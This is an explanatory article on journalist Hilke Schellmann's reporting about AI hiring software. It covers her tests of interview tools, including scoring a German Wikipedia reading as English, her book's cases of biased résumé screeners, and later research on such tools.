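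HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment. Intuit also denied the allegations and said it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. D.K. had inferred from the feedback's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software wrote it, which is thin evidence. If Friedman is right, the argument about automated scoring fails, but the complaint about captions doesn't depend on AI.

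## How did the video lead to the later investigations and the book?

Schellmann's next Journal article on hiring and her book *The Algorithm* both cover HireVue and the maker of DeepSense, the two companies in the 2018 video. In an October 2024 interview with Pioneers of AI, she said that she worked on AI stories for the Journal for a couple of years, began writing about hiring for other outlets, and came to feel that the subject "really warrants a book". In 2018 she relied on vendors' demonstrations and on critics for evidence, but by 2021 she was applying for invented jobs to see what the software would do.

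### January 2020: four forecasts

The Journal published Schellmann's *How Job Interviews Will Transform in the Next Decade* on 7 January 2020. In it, she forecast four changes: more personality profiling, scores for skills, tests in virtual reality and the use of biometric data. A Journal podcast from the same month, "AI Hiring, Never Retiring", also covered the subject.

The section on personality profiling was closest to the 2018 report. Schellmann expected more employers to use AI to profile applicants from social media, LinkedIn and other online text. Her example was Humantic, formerly DeepSense. The start-ups told her that an algorithm could do this instantly and cheaply, "with or without someone's consent", a point the video's companion article had already made about DeepSense. This time she also quoted a user, Tracy Levine, who helps companies select leaders. Levine said the tool helped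 her overcome her own biases. Some experts doubted that such profiles were as accurate as ordinary questionnaires. Organizational psychologists warned that a person's posts might reveal depression, and that employers who acted on this could be breaking the law.

The skills score would work like a credit score. Software would rate people's abilities from what they post online, probably starting with programmers, who often put their code on public sites such as GitHub. Jenny Yang, a former EEOC commissioner, compared this to using someone's high-school SAT score in hiring decisions for the rest of their life, and pointed out that such measures often correlate with wealth.

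Virtual-reality tests were already on sale. An applicant using the Israeli company ActiView's headset played a cognitive game and then dealt with a simulated job problem, such as an angry customer. Other makers hesitated to use headsets for hiring because the devices give some people vertigo. ActiView said its equipment reduced the problem and that applicants could ask for another test.

In the boldest forecast, computer scientists told Schellmann that within five years wearable devices would measure blood pressure, eye movements and skin conductivity to predict arousal and anxiety. Some experts thought employers might even compare an applicant's brain waves with those of successful employees, extending the high-performer benchmark beyond faces. Santosh Kumar, who develops wearable health technology at the University of Memphis, asked how anyone would know whether a brain signal meant stress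 or deep thought, the same problem Barrett had raised about interpreting scowls.

These doubts about accuracy are the main addition to the 2018 video, whose critic had spoken about law and ethics. But Schellmann still relied on what vendors and experts told her, and reported no test of her own. HireVue declined to comment on EPIC's complaint and said its technology "has less bias than traditional screening processes". Hilton, one of the clients in the 2018 report, now said it had used HireVue's assessments in the past, as "one data point among many".

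The decade in the headline runs to 2030, but HireVue soon moved away from the predicted use of biometrics, dropping facial analysis and then voice analysis from its scores. Ben Taylor, the company's former chief data scientist, made a better guess in the same article. He thought algorithms might emerge to help applicants tailor their online profiles to the screening software. He was thinking of social media, but applicants now do something similar when they use chatbots to write résumés and prepare interview answers.

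### 2021: an interview in German

Schellmann's next large project was a four-part series in *In Machines We Trust*, MIT Technology Review's podcast on automation. *Hired by an algorithm*, released on 23 June 2021, dealt with job-matching platforms. According to MIT Technology Review's summaries, later episodes covered AI interviews, games that employers use as tests, and services that help applicants beat the software. NYU Journalism also lists four articles that Schellmann wrote with Sheridan Wall, about interview software, bias in LinkedIn's job matching, discrimination against disabled people, and how to write a résumé for a machine.

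Kevin Parker, who had argued for HireVue in the video, appeared again in the second episode, In Machines We Trust's *Want a job?* (2021). This episode also featured Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University who studies employee selection, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University. Schellmann and the producers also talked to Barrett, O'Neil, and students at a job-training programme in Brooklyn for it.

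The episode's best-known material is an experiment on two interview products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. Schellmann and Wall, in *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, describe the procedure:

1. They posted a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on both systems.
2. They described their ideal candidate by choosing traits. On MyInterview they ranked characteristics such as attention to detail, and on Curious Thing they chose humility, adaptability and resilience.
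3. Schellmann applied. She first did Curious Thing's telephone interview normally, in English, and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency.
4. She took the interview again and answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated this and got another 6.
5. She read the same entry to MyInterview, which records answers on video. It produced a personality assessment and rated her a 73 per cent match for the job, in the top half of the people the reporters had asked to apply.

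MyInterview's speech recognition had transcribed the German as English words. The transcript began, "So humidity is desk a beat-up." Schellmann, whose first language is German, later told Sowash that she had been trying to get an error message, because vendors had always assured her that their systems rejected recordings they couldn't process.

Both companies offered explanations. Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, wrote that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". Schellmann told Sowash that the company said English and German lay close together in a "5D space". This isn't absurd, though the podcast's hosts laughed at it. Language software commonly represents speech as points in a space of many dimensions, with similar sounds near each other, and the two languages are related. That could explain the error, but it gives an employer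 no reason to trust the score.

Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said the software had taken personality traits from Schellmann's voice, not from the content of her answers. His explanation has some logic, since a person presumably has much the same personality in German as in English, but it works only if intonation reveals personality. Oswald told the reporters that intonation doesn't do so reliably and that employers can't use it for hiring. Donnelly's explanation also means that employers who chose their interview questions carefully got scores that ignored what candidates said in reply.

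The experiment was tiny, but one clear failure is enough to show that Curious Thing's test couldn't dependably tell English from another language. The second 6 makes a passing glitch unlikely. An employer who sees a 6 therefore can't tell whether the applicant speaks fair English or none. The scores were not meaningless, though, since Schellmann's real English earned 2.5 points more, and the software may have ranked people who did speak English quite well. The MyInterview result is harder to interpret because the article gives no score for the same applicant answering in English, so it is impossible to know whether switching to German made any difference.

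Schellmann told Sowash that as a journalist she works with a "sample size of two or five", which lets her say that "something is weird". That description is about right. If a tool badly misjudges one applicant in five, five randomly chosen tests will all miss the problem about a third of the time, so a clean result would have been weak evidence that a vendor's tool worked. Even one failure on something basic is informative, but it can't show how often ordinary applicants get a wrong score. To estimate that, she needed more people and academic partners, as in the audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, which she was working on during the same months.

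Other journalists were also testing these products. Schellmann and Wall cited a February 2021 investigation by Bavarian Public Broadcasting, which found that the German company Retorio's software assessed candidates differently when they changed the video background or wore glasses. But they also wrote that such systems may reduce bias and find better candidates than human interviewers do, and they quoted Mark Gray, a personnel manager who used Retorio as one of many data points and thought every company should have it.

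### 2024: *The Algorithm*

Hachette published *The Algorithm* on 2 January 2024, according to NetGalley. The book covers monitoring, promotion and firing as well as hiring. Schellmann told Knight Science Journalism (2024) that she had spoken to over two hundred people, including vendors, lawyers, psychologists, job applicants and whistleblowers. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in IE University's library catalogue, the book also draws on internal documents and real-world tests.

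Schellmann gave Sowash a practical reason for writing a book after years in video and audio. "How am I gonna explain a resume screening tool in video?" she asked, and said she needed words for that. HireVue's product suited video because viewers could watch a face and imagine software measuring it. A résumé screener takes in a document and puts out a number, with nothing in between to film. This may be partly why the 2018 episode concentrated on video interviews, even though résumé screeners affect many more applicants.

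The passages Nick quotes from the book cover both products in the video. Schellmann cites a DeepSense advertisement that offers employers an applicant's "real persona, not just the persona they want you to see". In another passage, HireVue's Mondragon analyses two seconds of Schellmann's own recorded interview. Her eyes went down, her head tilted and she said "umm", which he took as a change of thinking style. He told her that looking down often means deeper thinking and looking up can mean creativity. Schellmann took these claims to an independent psychologist, who said that sound science does not support "thinking styles" and that eye movements have no inherent meaning.

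Zuloaga was more cautious than Mondragon. She told Schellmann that the best way to find out whether people can do a job is to let them do it for a while, and that any interview, whether a human or a machine scores it, is "kind of a proxy" for that.

### "Thomas", "baseball" and "Africa"

The book's best-known examples are résumé screeners that rewarded irrelevant words. One treated the name Thomas as a sign of success. Another gave more weight to the word "baseball" than to "softball", which in the United States mostly favours men over women. One tool used "Syria" and "Canada" as predictors, which could amount to discrimination by national origin. Quartz reports that the employment lawyer Ken Willner found a screener that used the word "Africa".

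Lawyers and consultants, not Schellmann, found these words when employers brought them in to examine software, often during a trial period, and they told her about it. They could read technical reports that vendors keep from journalists and applicants, so they had better access than she could have got by sending in résumés. But she doesn't name the products when she describes these cases in interviews, and outsiders can't check her accounts. Employers may also have dropped some of these tools during a trial, before the software rejected anyone. The consultant who found "baseball" advised the client not to use the tool.

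It is unclear how common these faults are. John Scott of the consulting firm APTMetrics found problems in all five résumé screeners he examined, while Willner found problematic variables in about a quarter of those he examined. They may have applied different standards or seen different products. Even the lower figure is high for software that makes decisions about people's jobs. Willner said that in his experience, vendors had never discovered the bias themselves.

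A vendor that checks only pass rates could easily miss it. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 200 of each would pass on merit. Forty of the men mention baseball and 40 of the women mention softball, and 16 of the 40 in each group deserve to pass. If the screener passes everyone who mentions baseball and rejects everyone who mentions softball, 224 men and 184 women pass. The ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule even though the screener has rejected 16 qualified women for mentioning softball. Someone who reads the list of keywords will see the problem immediately.

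Removing absurd keywords won't prevent all discrimination, because some discriminatory signals do predict performance. Schellmann told Pioneers of AI that Walmart wanted to hire people who would stay longer. A survey had shown that employees with a friend or acquaintance at the store stayed longer, and a pilot test confirmed it. The test also showed that Asian American applicants mostly had such contacts and African American applicants did not. Unlike the name Thomas, this criterion was related to the job, but using it would still have disadvantaged Black applicants.

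### Testing as an applicant

Schellmann told Knight Science Journalism that she had never needed to go through automated hiring herself, so she tested the tools to understand what applicants face. She played the games, submitted résumés and recorded interviews, often through the free trials that vendors offer to customers. She also asked disabled people to try the tests. One game required her to hit the space bar as fast as possible, and she wondered what this had to do with any job. A quadriplegic man who tried it with her asked how people with motor disabilities were supposed to do it.

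In the same interview she concluded that many of the tools "do not work as advertised" and further marginalize women, people of colour and disabled people. Her own experiments support the first claim better than the second. The German interviews showed a basic failure of measurement but didn't compare groups of applicants, and her evidence of bias by sex and race comes mostly from the lawyers and consultants.

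Her account of losing faith in facial analysis also varies in strength. She told Publishers Weekly that "the magic got chipped away" as she talked to vendors and applicants, and Quartz reports that she realized there was no science behind facial analysis. She told Sowash there wasn't "a whole lot of science", which fits the evidence better because HireVue did report a small contribution from nonverbal data.

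### Not a return to human hiring

Schellmann urges readers to "fight back now" in the subtitle of *The Algorithm*, but she doesn't want employers to give up software. "I'm actually not advocating to go back to human hiring," she told Sowash, because she considers human hiring very flawed too. She told Pioneers of AI that training people out of their biases has not worked well, that hiring needs the right technology, and that she is "not anti-AI at all". She has suggested that universities or non-profit groups test hiring tools on a large scale, and perhaps build a résumé screener that anyone could inspect and use.

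When the host of Pioneers of AI asked whether AI can do better than people, Schellmann said she couldn't answer because nobody had done the long-term studies. She had described such a study to Sowash, in which employers would hire thousands of people, including those the software had rejected, and follow them for years. The rejected applicants are essential for comparison. If a tool passes 100 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them do well, it looks useful, but if 540 of the other 900 would also have done well, the employer could have done just as well by picking names at random.

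Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel later answered part of the question with an experiment. According to Chicago Booth, they randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to get an offer and to stay in the job. This evidence favours the software and is much stronger than anything Schellmann could have gathered alone. But human recruiters judged every interview and made every decision, so the experiment shows that AI can be good at asking questions, not whether it should score the answers.

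In October 2025, TED Radio Hour's *AI is screening your resume* described Schellmann as still finding the tools buggy and biased. Newer evidence supports both criticisms. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes an analysis of real hiring recommendations that found significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. The analysis also found that people who applied to several employers using the same vendor were more likely to be rejected by all of them than if the employers had decided independently. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* reported a hands-on test, much like Schellmann's, of two recruitment platforms, in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.
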